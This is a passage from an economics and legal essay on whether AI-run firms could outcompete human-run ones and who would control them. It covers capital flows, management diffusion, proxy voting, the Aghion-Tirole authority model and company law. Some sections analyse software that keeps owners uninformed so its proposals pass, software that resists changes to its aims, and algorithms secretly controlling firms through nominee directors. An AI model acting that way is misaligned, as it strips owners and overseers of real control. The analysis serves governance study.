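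Investors excited about AI might keep funding machine-run firms for years without good results, but prejudice against machine managers could just as easily keep money from good ones. In both cases, investors would be acting on their beliefs about returns. *Market Competition and Selection* warns that economists know little about how selection works when markets are incomplete.

### Why high returns attract enough money to end them

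*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) examines why people put money into funds that have done well recently, even though those funds generally do not go on beating the market. It explains how money can follow skill very quickly and still leave investors with no extra return.

Suppose a fund manager can beat the market by 6 percentage points on a small amount of money. She has only so many good ideas, and large trades move prices against her, so every extra $100 million in the fund lowers its return by one point. She charges a fee of 1%. With $200 million, the fund beats the market by 4 points before the fee and 3 after it, so investors send her more money. They stop when the fund reaches $500 million, where it beats the market by 1 point and the fee takes all of it. In general, if α is the manager's advantage on the first dollar, f the fee, and a the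 amount by which each extra unit of money lowers the return, the fund stops growing at

q = (α − f)/a.

Investors in the $500 million fund earn no more than they would from the market, even though the manager is as skilled as before and collects $5 million a year.

If machine-run firms worked this way, investors would quickly put money into them until their returns fell to the level of other firms. Machine-run and human-run companies would then earn the same return even if software were better at management. The amount of money the machine-run firms managed would be more informative than their returns, just as a fund's size is a better measure of its manager's skill than its latest return.

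The model also makes it risky to extend the share equation far into the future, because an advantage of 20 points might attract capital for five years and then disappear. Machine-run firms would be left with whatever share they had reached, and the size of that share would depend mainly on a. Patel's claim that an automated firm could copy itself into a hundred industries implies that a is very small. If each extra $100 million lowered the return by a tenth of a point, the fund in the example would grow to $5 billion before investors stopped adding money.

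Capital moves between investment funds unusually easily, because an investor can switch funds in a day. A factory is harder to fund, build and close, so capital should move more slowly in most other industries.

### How well do real markets sort firms?

If markets quickly eliminated worse firms, companies in the same industry would be about equally productive. They aren't. Syverson (2011), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within a typical US manufacturing industry, a factory near the top of the range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. (The comparison is between the 90th and 10th percentiles, so it leaves out the extremes.)

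Customers and banks respond to things other than efficiency. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied American factories making 11 simple products, including concrete, white bread and ice. Most research measures a factory's productivity by its sales, which makes a factory that charges high prices look efficient. For these products, the researchers could measure physical output separately from prices. They found that a factory's survival depended on its profitability, which reflects demand as well as efficiency, and that differences in demand affected survival more than differences in efficiency did.

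An inefficient bicycle shop can similarly survive because it is next to a railway station or because people like its mechanics. A machine-run rival would need to win over those customers as well as have lower costs. The study also found that new factories charged less than established ones, so they had looked less efficient in sales data than they were. The same might happen to young machine-run firms if they cut prices to attract customers.

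Manufacturers can lose a lot of output when capital is in the wrong firms. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) assumes that capital and workers should move between firms until an extra unit of either is worth the same everywhere, and uses the remaining gaps to estimate the lost output. If China had allocated capital and labour as well as the United States did, its manufacturers would have produced 30–50% more from the same resources, and India's would have produced 40–60% more. American manufacturing would itself have gained roughly 30–40% by closing all its gaps.

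Some of those gaps may come from data errors or the cost of moving equipment, in which case the true losses are smaller. The estimates also describe China and India in the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s. Still, large differences between firms in the value of capital persisted for years in both countries without investors eliminating them.

Selection seems to have been getting weaker in the United States. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) examined why workers were moving between businesses less than in the 1980s. It found that changes in productivity had come to differ more between businesses, which gave them more reason to grow or shrink, but that businesses were adjusting their employment less in response. A firm that became more productive in the 2000s therefore added fewer workers than a similar firm would have two decades earlier.

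This trend is some evidence against the view that machine-run firms will win by growing. The study is about jobs, though, and growth may have slowed partly because hiring has become harder or more expensive. A firm that can expand by running more software would avoid much of that difficulty.

### Good management spreads slowly

The adoption route depends on firms copying their rivals' management methods. Evidence on earlier improvements in management suggests that many firms won't copy them for a long time.

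For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm on 18 practices, such as tracking performance, setting sensible targets and promoting people who did well. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But many badly managed firms were still in business. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that passed control to the eldest son.

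If Ruth insisted on making her son the chief executive of Pell Street, the company might do worse for years without failing. The same could happen at a company whose owner insists on a human manager. Strong competition would make either choice harder to sustain, as the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* also implies.

A correlation between management scores and profit doesn't prove that management causes the profit, since successful firms may just be able to afford better managers. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Does Management Matter?*, an experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month examining the factories in every firm, then four more months helping managers in a randomly selected group to introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording quality defects, keeping the stockroom in order and maintaining looms before they broke. Productivity in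 this group rose by 17% in the first year.

The practices were neither new nor secret, but many owners had not heard of them, and others doubted that they would be profitable. Competition did not force owners to adopt them, partly because tariffs kept foreign cloth out and new firms found it hard to enter. Better-managed firms also grew slowly, because owners were reluctant to trust anybody outside the family with a factory. Firm size was more closely related to the number of male relatives the owner had than to the quality of management.

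Some of the same researchers returned to the factories nine years later. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the factories that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they adopted but were still clearly better managed than the others. Many practices had spread to other factories in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers left and that directors didn't have enough time.

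The sample is small and comes from one industry, but this was an experiment, and the 17% improvement it found did not spread to competitors for most of a decade. A machine-run firm could have an advantage here. Software that managed one factory well could also manage the owner's second factory, without the need for a trusted relative to run it, and the firm would not lose a practice because someone left. Persuading the owner to try the software would still be difficult.

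There is less evidence on AI itself, and most of it concerns older forms of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to follow manufacturers that adopted AI. Productivity and profitability fell at first, especially at older businesses. Part of the fall at older factories came from abandoning established ways of managing production. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster over time.

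These results suggest that a firm could be right to adopt AI and still fall behind its competitors for several years. An investor who looked only at recent profits would move money away from it. The survivors' growth may also overstate AI's benefits somewhat, because the comparison leaves out firms that closed.

*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured investment in AI by how many AI specialists US companies employed. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they developed new products. The gains went largely to companies that were already big, so early AI strengthened established human-run firms at least as much as it helped newcomers replace them. Both studies predate AI agents that can do a manager's work, and neither compares firms run by people with firms run by algorithms.

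### Could machine-run firms escape these delays?

Many of the delays come from people. Managers forget practices, owners don't trust outsiders, and a company has to find and train workers before it can grow. Supporters of the argument can reply that past evidence is a poor guide to firms without these limits. Chatterji and colleagues note that companies usually take years to develop the procedures and know-how that make a new technology profitable. If AI agents can develop these themselves, the delay might be much shorter.

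Customers could respond faster too. Chatterji and colleagues point out that an AI shopping assistant would not get tired of hunting for bargains. At present a rider may never learn that another shop sells the same tyre for a dollar less, but an assistant could check every shop before each purchase. Even a small difference in cost might then move a lot of business within weeks, long before reinvested profits had any noticeable effect. The Pell Street board's arithmetic seems to require a faster mechanism of this kind.

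Start-ups might also need less money, so venture capitalists could back more of them and find the good ones sooner. But Chatterji and colleagues think large companies may have better access to computing power and closer relationships with AI developers. If only a few developers supply the best models, they could raise prices and keep much of the profit that machine-run firms would otherwise use to grow.

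BCG (2026) expects new companies built around AI to have far lower costs in knowledge-intensive work than established firms. But it also expects the technology gap to close within two to three years, because everybody can buy similar models. A lead that short would shift little capital. In the share equation, if machine-run firms grow by 100% a year for three years while others grow by 10%, their share of capital rises from 1% to about 6%. After that, they would need some other advantage to keep gaining share.

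The effects would differ between industries. BCG expects competition in retailing to pass almost all of the gains from AI to customers within a few years, whereas it finds that shareholders in financial services have kept most of the gains. Retailers would therefore face strong pressure to automate but have little extra profit to fund growth. BCG sells advice to the companies it is warning, and its timings are best treated as rough guesses.

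Capital is also an incomplete measure of which firms are winning. BCG warns established companies about newcomers that take only the most profitable part of their business. For example, a machine-run service might appraise used bicycles so accurately that every shop paid it a fee for each purchase. Pell Street would keep its workshop, customers and sales, but much of its profit would go to the service. Machine-run firms would then earn much of the bicycle trade's income while owning very little of its capital.

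In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) challenge the idea that capable enough AI will remove such delays. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's capabilities will. They contrast their view with "technological determinism", which holds that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will remove every obstacle.

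Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may discover promising drugs much faster than people do, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. They don't treat this delay as permanent, and want researchers to ask whether testing could become faster without becoming less safe. They also mention self-driving cars, which have met resistance despite being safer than human drivers.

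A machine-run bicycle company would face similar obstacles, and faster software would do little to shorten the delays. The company could copy its buying software in seconds, but a landlord might take three weeks to approve the lease, and the council three months to approve a sign. A bank might refuse to lend until the company had two years of accounts. Mechanics would still need training, and riders would need time to decide whether they trusted the company's work.

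Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Choosing a company's strategy is also open-ended, and owners may not learn for years whether the choice was good. Investors would then have trouble telling a good machine manager from a lucky one, which would slow the movement of capital even if some of the managers were excellent.

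However, slow organisational change could favour machine-run newcomers. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI with electricity, which did little for productivity until manufacturers redesigned their factories around it. If established firms take twenty years to reorganise around AI, a firm that starts with the right organisation has twenty years to take their customers. The delays that protect human managers from the adoption route therefore expose their firms to the replacement route.

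Delays that originate outside firms slow both machine-run and human-run firms, and their length varies widely between markets. A business that sells data to other companies' software may need no premises or mechanics, and its customers can automatically compare it with a competitor and switch the same day. If machine-run firms perform better, they could dominate a market like that within a few years. A hospital needs buildings, licences, specialists and patients' trust, so a better-run hospital could take decades to displace its neighbour.

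## If machine-run firms won, who would control them?

Machine-run firms would still have shareholders, however fast they grew. Those shareholders could have the software replaced, and they would receive the profits. If software turned Pell Street into the largest bicycle dealer in the country, Ruth would own 60% of it and be far richer and more powerful than she was when Gwen ran one workshop.

The main objection to the claim that machines would take control is that a manager who earns a lot for a company's owners has not taken the company from them.

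*How to Count AIs* proposes a similar type of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run but identifiable people would have to own. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the AIs could not bind the company without it. According to the paper, A-corps with poor internal controls would squander their money and fail, and the survivors would pursue coherent goals that generally matched those of their senior AI managers. So an A-corp could pursue something its registered owner did not want.

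The objection therefore depends on whether shareholders can tell in practice that a manager is serving them badly, and whether they have an affordable way to remove it.

### Buying out a bad manager

In 1965 the law professor Henry Manne described what he called the market for corporate control, which lets shareholders get rid of bad managers without having to understand the business. Suppose a listed chain of bicycle shops has a million shares and no large shareholder. Poor management keeps the share price at $8, but a rival thinks the shares would be worth $12 if the chain were better run. The rival offers $10 a share, buys the company and replaces the managers. The old shareholders gain $2 million and, if the rival is right, it gains $2 million less its costs. The threat of such a takeover gives managers a reason to keep the share price up.

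McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, credits Manne with overturning the view that managers could exploit small shareholders almost at will. McChesney quotes Manne as writing that the market for corporate control gives small shareholders "power and protection commensurate with their interest in corporate affairs". If that is right, the market should also protect them from bad software. An AI manager that wasted money would lower the share price, and somebody would then buy the company and install a different system.

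Takeovers could also spread machine management much faster than reinvested profits could, because a buyer who thinks software would run a company better can buy it this year, without waiting for it to lose its customers. But a takeover makes sense only if the buyer expects a large improvement, so it is much less of a threat to a board that is a little slow than to one that manages badly. In the earlier example, a human board's lease reviews cost Pell Street 2.5% of its profit. If removing such a board raised the value of the chain's shares by the same proportion, from $8 to $8.20, nobody would pay $10 for them.

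Takeovers have weaknesses as a check on managers even when the managers are human. Manne assumed that share prices closely track the quality of management. Cheffins and Armour (2016) explain that this assumption matters most in a hostile takeover, because the target's board is unlikely to open its private records to the bidder. The bidder then has to rely heavily on the share price, which helps only if it reflects what is happening inside the company. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the research on mergers, concludes that the evidence suggests the takeover market produces "no meaningful benefits at all". This conclusion may be too harsh, since the fear of a takeover could improve companies that never receive a bid, an effect that is hard to measure. Still, the evidence gives little reason to be confident that takeovers would keep AI managers in line.

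If nearly every company is run by AI software with the same faults, a takeover only replaces one faulty manager with another, and the faults would not show in the share price.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows how an owner can keep every legal right and still decide very little. In the model, a principal, such as an owner or a board, and an agent, such as a manager, face several possible projects for each decision. The projects look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would do serious damage, so someone who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one.

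The principal finds out which project is best for her with probability E, and the agent finds out with probability e. If the principal knows, she chooses. If only the agent knows, he proposes the project he prefers and she approves it. If neither knows, no project goes ahead.

Put Ruth in the principal's place and the software in the agent's. She has little time and learns enough to judge for herself with probability 0.10. The software succeeds with probability 0.95. The possible results are:

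- Ruth decides: E = 0.10, or 10% of matters.
- The software's proposal prevails: (1 − E)e = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%.
- Nobody decides: (1 − E)(1 − e) = 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

Ruth could legally overrule the software every time, but she approves 85.5% of the matters without being able to judge them, because she expects to do worse by refusing.

This may suit her very well. It depends on how far the software's aims agree with hers, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. Let B be Ruth's gain from the project that is best for her, and let α be the fraction of B that she gets on average when the software picks its own favourite. In a simple version of the model, α is the chance that both prefer the same project. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, Ruth can expect

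B × (E + (1 − E)eα).

If B is $1,000, the result varies greatly with α:

| Congruence (α) | Ruth's average gain per decision |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | $955 |
| 0.9 | $870 |
| 0.5 | $528 |
| 0.1 | $186 |

The software's proposal prevails 85.5% of the time in every row, so an outsider who counted approvals could not tell whether the owner was content or was losing most of what her company could earn. Refusing everything she can't judge would leave Ruth with $100, so even in the bottom row she does better by approving.

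Aghion and Tirole note that this complete deference follows from their assumption that the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Without that assumption, Ruth has more reason to refuse. Suppose a project she wouldn't have chosen costs her $9,000, while the right one still earns her $1,000. She then gains on average from blind approval only if α is above 0.9. She could sensibly approve an order for inner tubes on much weaker evidence of shared aims than she would need before mortgaging the workshop.

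Good software also gives Ruth less reason to learn. In the model, the value of becoming informed is (1 − αe)B. When α is 0.9 and the software knows the answer half the time, her knowledge is worth $550 per decision. Once the software knows it 95% of the time, her knowledge is worth $145, and she may reasonably stop reading the reports. This becomes dangerous if an update from the supplier later lowers α from 0.9 to 0.5, because her knowledge would be valuable again but she would no longer know enough to notice the change.

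A human manager in the model puts less effort into finding good projects if the owner keeps overruling him, which is one reason for owners to hold back. Ruth can probably overrule software as often as she likes without reducing its effort. But she can't motivate it with a bonus, so she would have to bring its aims closer to hers by choosing different software, having it trained differently or limiting what it may do. Aghion and Tirole mostly assume, for simplicity, that the agent doesn't respond to money, which fits software better than it fits most managers.

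If the software had aims of its own, she would also have to be careful with its reports. In the model, an agent gains from helping the principal understand a decision only if his own congruence, the fraction of his benefit that he keeps when she chooses, is greater than e. With e at 0.95, their aims would have to be almost identical. Otherwise, he does better by keeping her uninformed and having her approve his proposals.

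### What slow review costs

Competition can lead a careful owner to approve everything. Aghion and Tirole analyse a principal who can study a proposal for as long as she likes, but can profit from it only until a certain date.

Suppose an opportunity will last T weeks, and in each week of study Ruth has a chance h of discovering the best project. Waiting a week costs her the profit she would have made by approving at once, which is α times the full weekly profit. The benefit of waiting is the chance h of improving all the remaining weeks by a fraction 1 − α. If she ignores interest, she should approve without any study when

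T ≤ α / (h(1 − α)).

With α at 0.8 and h at 0.1, the limit is 40 weeks. If the opportunity lasts a year, Ruth should study the proposal for up to 12 weeks before giving up and approving it. If her rivals' software finds and fills every gap in the market within two months, she should approve it immediately, even if α is only 0.5, which lowers the limit to ten weeks. Competition has shortened the time in which she could earn anything by using her own judgement, but it has not changed her rights or made the software more trustworthy.

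Most governing decisions are less urgent. By the same reasoning, a choice that will affect Pell Street for ten years, such as whether to sell the company, is worth months of study. The need for speed therefore threatens governing control much less than operating control.

### How managers gained control from shareholders

Owners have lost control of companies before, without the law changing or anyone deciding that they should. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, describes how this happened in the largest American companies. As the companies grew, their shares spread among so many people that no shareholder owned enough to influence how the company was run. Shareholders could still elect the directors, but the existing management chose the candidates and collected the votes of shareholders who didn't attend the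 meeting. In practice, managers who owned few shares picked the people who were supposed to supervise them. Berle and Means judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest companies outside finance.

Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why shareholders let this happen. Suppose it costs $300 to investigate a proposal, and the investigation would save Pell Street $1,000. Ruth's 60% share of the saving is $600, so she investigates. Ines, with 10%, would get only $100, so she leaves it to somebody else. In a company with a million equal shareholders, each would gain a tenth of a cent. The agent usually keeps more real authority when there are many owners, although a large group can sometimes monitor better than one person if each member can do some of the checking at little cost.

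The precedent supports the claim that owners can lose control while keeping their legal rights. It also shows that they can still make money after losing control, since American shareholders went on receiving dividends and many became rich. But it applies mainly to companies owned by many small shareholders. In much of continental Europe, large companies have usually had a family, a bank or another big shareholder who could dismiss the managers, as Ruth can.

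Shareholders later recovered some of their control. Takeovers gave managers a reason to worry about the share price, and companies began to pay executives partly in shares. Savings moved into pension and investment funds, which held much bigger stakes than most individuals and had the staff to study proposals. Activist investors could buy a few per cent of a company and ask the funds to help them replace directors.

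None of this gave shareholders routine control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole describe an owner who lets the agent act freely but can take back control at a cost, for instance through a takeover or a contest for board seats. The owner intervenes only when the expected loss is greater than that cost. Suppose Pell Street's software wastes $10,000 a year, and replacing it would cost $60,000 in new systems, lost records and months of disruption. Ruth would need six years to recover the money, so she might put up with the waste. If the replacement cost $5,000, she would recover it in six months. Ruth has 60% of the votes in both cases, but the software has far more freedom in the first.

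### Who votes the shares?

The funds that helped shareholders regain influence now hold shares in thousands of companies and can't study them all. They vote by proxy, sending instructions instead of attending meetings, and many have long relied on someone else's recommendations.

*(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) traces this practice to a 1988 letter from the US Department of Labor, which treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to the people whose money it manages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, adopted a similar principle in 2003. Investment firms came to believe they had to vote on everything, and they turned to proxy advisers, companies that recommend how to vote and can also cast the votes. Daly, a critic of the industry who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, complains that a few advisers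 gained influence over American companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". Investment firms were always free to ignore the advice, but as Daly describes them, they closely resemble Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, who approves proposals because she has too many to examine.

AI is taking over some of this work. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using the two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, for its votes at US companies. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, says the business manages more than $7 trillion and is the first major asset manager to make such a move. It replaced the advisers with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ, on which Torrenzano says it relies solely. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, describe a more limited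 role, in which Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers.

On that description, people at JPMorgan still have formal authority over the votes. Their real authority depends on how often they could spot a bad recommendation. If each meeting had ten votes, 3,000 meetings a year would produce 30,000 recommendations. But JPMorgan built the platform for its own use, so some of the power that ISS and Glass Lewis lost may have gone to the JPMorgan employees who set the platform's instructions.

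Daly has encouraged the use of AI for proxy voting. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he sees "a compelling opportunity" for firms with large portfolios, but thinks systems able to cast votes as well as recommend them should not replace human judgement. A person who approved 30,000 recommendations without reading them would formally meet that condition without exercising any judgement.

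Small shareholders can now automate their votes too. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) describes programmes that let individuals give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. The SEC's staff cleared the first, at Exxon Mobil, in 2025. In September 2026 they cleared versions at Goldman Sachs and Tesla, and said any company could copy Tesla's. Individuals vote about 30% of their shares, compared with about 77% for institutions, so a successful programme could change results. Companies don't have to offer a standing instruction to vote against the board, and one activist called the design "blatantly one-sided". Few companies used such programmes in the 2026 voting season.

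These programmes don't require AI, but they would matter a great deal at a company whose board approved whatever its software proposed. Shareholders with a standing instruction to follow the board would in effect be following the software. Their vote is supposed to check the board, but they would be approving decisions that no person had examined.

Large funds may also vote less. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the SEC said investment advisers and their clients could agree not to vote at all, an option it considered especially relevant to index funds. A fund can also copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote (mirror voting) or follow its own investors' preferences (pass-through voting).

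Mirror voting, in which index funds split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, could give one large shareholder control of a company. Suppose a founder owns 20% of the shares, index funds own 30%, and individuals own the other 50% but vote only 30% of those shares. The founder casts 20 votes for every 15 from individuals, or 57% of the votes the funds would copy, and so wins every contest with a fifth of the company. If the funds voted independently, the founder would have about 31% of the votes cast.

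Pass-through voting gives ordinary investors a say in how their funds vote. According to Almazora, the number of people using Vanguard's programme rose from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year. Weighted by investment size, 38% chose a policy of following company boards, 28% chose Vanguard's own policy, and 1% chose mirror voting. So even investors who use the programme often defer to company boards or to Vanguard.

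Shareholders have not become completely passive. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholders' own proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, the highest in recent years. But shareholders submitted fewer proposals and may have dropped the weaker ones, which would raise the average even if investors were no more willing to oppose a board.

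### When software acts for both sides

AI could strengthen owners as well as managers. A shareholder with ten shares has no reason to spend an evening reading a company's annual report, but an AI assistant might read it for a few cents and warn her about an unusual bonus. If millions of shareholders had such assistants, they could solve much of the problem Berle and Means described. Ruth could also use one AI to check the work of another.

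The benefit to Ruth depends on whose aims her adviser follows. Suppose Pell Street's managing software has a congruence of only 0.5 with her, so that her average gain is $528 per decision. She buys an advisory system that can identify the best project with probability 0.80. Ruth still judges 10% of matters herself. In the rest, she follows the adviser when it has an answer and the managing software when it doesn't. She therefore follows the adviser in 72% of matters and the managing software in 17.1%, while 0.9% go undecided.

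If the adviser's congruence with Ruth is 0.95, her average gain rises to $870. If the adviser shares the manager's faults and has a congruence of 0.5, her average gain is only $546. She would have paid for a second system that intervened in most decisions but added almost nothing to her gain. This is more likely if the adviser is built on the same model as the manager.

Even with the better adviser, Ruth makes no more of the decisions herself than before. She gets what she wants more often because the software that now prevails serves her interests, and she has to rely on a system she can't fully check to confirm that it does. She could test the adviser on old decisions whose results she knows, or buy a third system to look for disagreements between the other two.

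Fagan expects that owners might eventually hand even this broad supervision to machines. Fagan compares the manager who remains in a heavily automated company to a trustee, who protects property for somebody else and makes few business decisions. Ruth would be more like the trust's beneficiary. She would receive the income and could complain if it stopped, but would know little about how the business earned it.

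### Machines, a few owners or the suppliers

The real authority Ruth lost might have passed to the company that supplies the software rather than to the software itself. In a larger firm, it might have passed to a shareholder with enough votes and expertise to keep the software in check.

| Who has governing control | Who could change the software's aims | Who gets most of the gains |
|---|---|---|
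| Machines | Nobody, at a cost the company could survive | The shareholders, for as long as the software pays them |
| A few human owners | Shareholders with large stakes | The same shareholders |
| Model suppliers | The developers, through training and updates | The developers, through their fees |

Control by a few owners is the most likely result in companies that already have a majority owner like Ruth. Such an owner doesn't need to win over other shareholders or wait for a takeover, and she has enough at stake to pay for independent checks. Automation could increase her power, because a company with no staff has no senior managers to resign or refuse an order. The same would be true of a founder who benefits from mirror voting. People would still control business, but far fewer of them, as in the scenario of a single conglomerate whose AI agents invest everyone's money.

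Model suppliers can gain power without owning shares in the companies that use their products, just as proxy advisers did. Suppose Pell Street earns $120,000 a year with a supplier's software and $80,000 without it. If no other product is as good, the supplier can charge almost $40,000 a year before Ruth is better off cancelling. She would keep her votes and her legal right to the profit, but the supplier would take nearly all the extra money. *How to Count AIs* says that, under present arrangements, the returns from automation will quite likely go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. It answers fears of a wealthy class of AI-run companies partly by arguing that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

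A software supplier would control its customers' companies if it could decide what they do. High fees alone would only give it a share of their profits. The supplier might use an update to make the software favour its own payment service or refuse to negotiate with its competitors. If half the firms in an industry used the product, their policies could all change on the same day without a vote by any of their boards.

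Ruth's best protection would be a choice of suppliers. If there were several good products and she could move her records between them, Pell Street could leave a supplier that abused its position, and competition would keep fees down. If the company ran a downloaded copy of a model on its own computers, the supplier also couldn't change it overnight. Concentration among proxy advisers has already worried the US government. Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department cited concerns about concentrated market power when it withdrew a 1987 letter saying it would not take action against ISS.

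The supplier has its own shareholders and directors, so humans would still be in control unless its board had lost real authority to its software. Machines would fully control business only if boards lost that authority at the suppliers as well as at their customers. Kulveit and colleagues allow for something like this in their account of gradual disempowerment, since they expect competition to push every firm to give up oversight. But a supplier that develops AI knows more about it than a bicycle company does, and it can retrain the model instead of only accepting or rejecting the model's proposals. It should be among the last firms to lose control of its software, unless it stops checking to save money or time.

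### How to find out who is in control

Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to measure real authority, including asking people in the organisation, looking at who benefits from its decisions, and counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate. They warn that the count can be misleading, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. If Pell Street's software has learned that Ruth will never sell the workshop, it may stop suggesting a sale. Ruth then has considerable power even though she hasn't used it for years.

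A company could get better evidence by testing its directors. An auditor might insert 20 faulty proposals among several hundred real ones and prevent any that the board approved from taking effect. If the directors caught two, their chance of judging a proposal correctly would be roughly the 0.10 in Ruth's example. If they caught 18, a long record of approvals would be much less worrying. Repeating the test every year would show whether they were losing the ability to judge.

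The company could also test whether it can replace the software. It might run one shop for a month with a rival product, or with a person in charge, and measure the loss. A small loss would mean the owners could use their right to replace the software, but if the shop nearly collapsed, that right would exist only in law. A failed trial would not show whether the supplier or the software itself had gained control.

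To distinguish those cases, a researcher would have to look at what happens when people's wishes conflict with the software's behaviour. If large shareholders ask for higher dividends and the software reliably pays them, the owners are in control. If many unrelated companies change policy after an update, in ways that benefit the developer, the developer is in control. The clearest evidence of machine control would be software that kept pursuing an aim after both the owners and the developer had tried to change that aim. Poor results alone wouldn't show machine control, because a firm can also do badly when its software follows a foolish instruction.

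Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whom outsiders try to win over, since people who want something from an organisation tend to approach whoever can grant it. A landlord who wants to keep Pell Street as a tenant might take Ruth to lunch, lobby the software's developer, or rewrite the lease so that the software rates it more highly.

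## Can a company legally be directed or owned by an algorithm?

Ruth can dismiss the software that runs Pell Street only because company law recognises her as an owner with votes. An algorithm cannot hold shares or a board seat in its own name in the United States, Britain or Germany. But people can already let software make nearly all of a company's decisions, and some legal scholars think US law also allows a company to have no human owner.

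### Who can be a director?

| Law | Who must be human | Can a company do without a human director? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Every director | Probably, if its founding document replaces the board |
| US Model Business Corporation Act | Every director | Yes, if the shareholders agree to replace the board |
| United Kingdom | At least one director | No, but some partnerships need no directors |
| Germany (private companies) | Every managing director | No |

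Delaware's exception comes from its General Corporation Law, which requires a board to manage each company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the company's certificate of incorporation. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, reads this as permission to have no board at all. To test this reading, he registered BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate puts a limited liability company (LLC) in charge instead of a board. An LLC is a flexible US business form whose rules come mostly from a private operating agreement. Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing, which is reasonable evidence that a Delaware company can do without human directors. But the acceptance is not a ruling that the certificate's terms are valid, and a court could still find that they aren't.

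Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states follow, shareholders of a private company can agree to abolish the board and give its powers to someone else, including another company. The agreement lapses if the company goes public.

British and German law are stricter. According to Bayern, Burri and colleagues in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), a British company can appoint other companies as directors as long as at least one director is human. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban corporate directors, but the ban had not taken effect when they wrote. However, two companies can form a British limited liability partnership, which has no board, and agree that it will do whatever a program decides. They would still have to handle its accounts and official returns.

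In Germany, shareholders who knowingly or very carelessly let a disqualified person run a private company must compensate the company for the damage. The provision refers to a person, so it is unclear whether it covers software.

A human director might only follow orders. LoPucki describes a large trade in nominee directors, people hired to sit on company boards and do as they are told. Typical contracts require the nominee to act on written instructions and resign on request. Two people had each held more than 4,000 directorships. The law requires directors to act in what they believe are the company's best interests, but LoPucki finds that the trade in nominees flourishes anyway. If software controlled a holding company with most of Pell Street's votes, it could hire a nominee and replace anyone who disobeyed.

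It would be much harder for an algorithm to control a listed company secretly. Investors expect well-known directors, and US law requires anyone who controls more than 5% of the shares to disclose it. LoPucki concludes that an algorithm could hide its control only through securities fraud.

### How much can directors leave to software?

Pell Street's board could delegate management to software, as it did to Gwen, but the directors would keep their legal duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware's courts have also expected directors to oversee the company. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings.

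Suppose Pell Street's software starts buying stolen bicycles. If the directors receive a monthly list of suspicious purchases and investigate them, they have probably done their duty, even if a few stolen bicycles get through. They could be personally liable if they never asked for such a list, or if they read that a fifth of the serial numbers matched police reports and did nothing. The law doesn't require them to understand how the software sets its prices in either case.

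Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's staff or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The provision does not mention software. Directors could argue they relied on the engineers who tested the software, but this defence would be weak if nobody had tested it.

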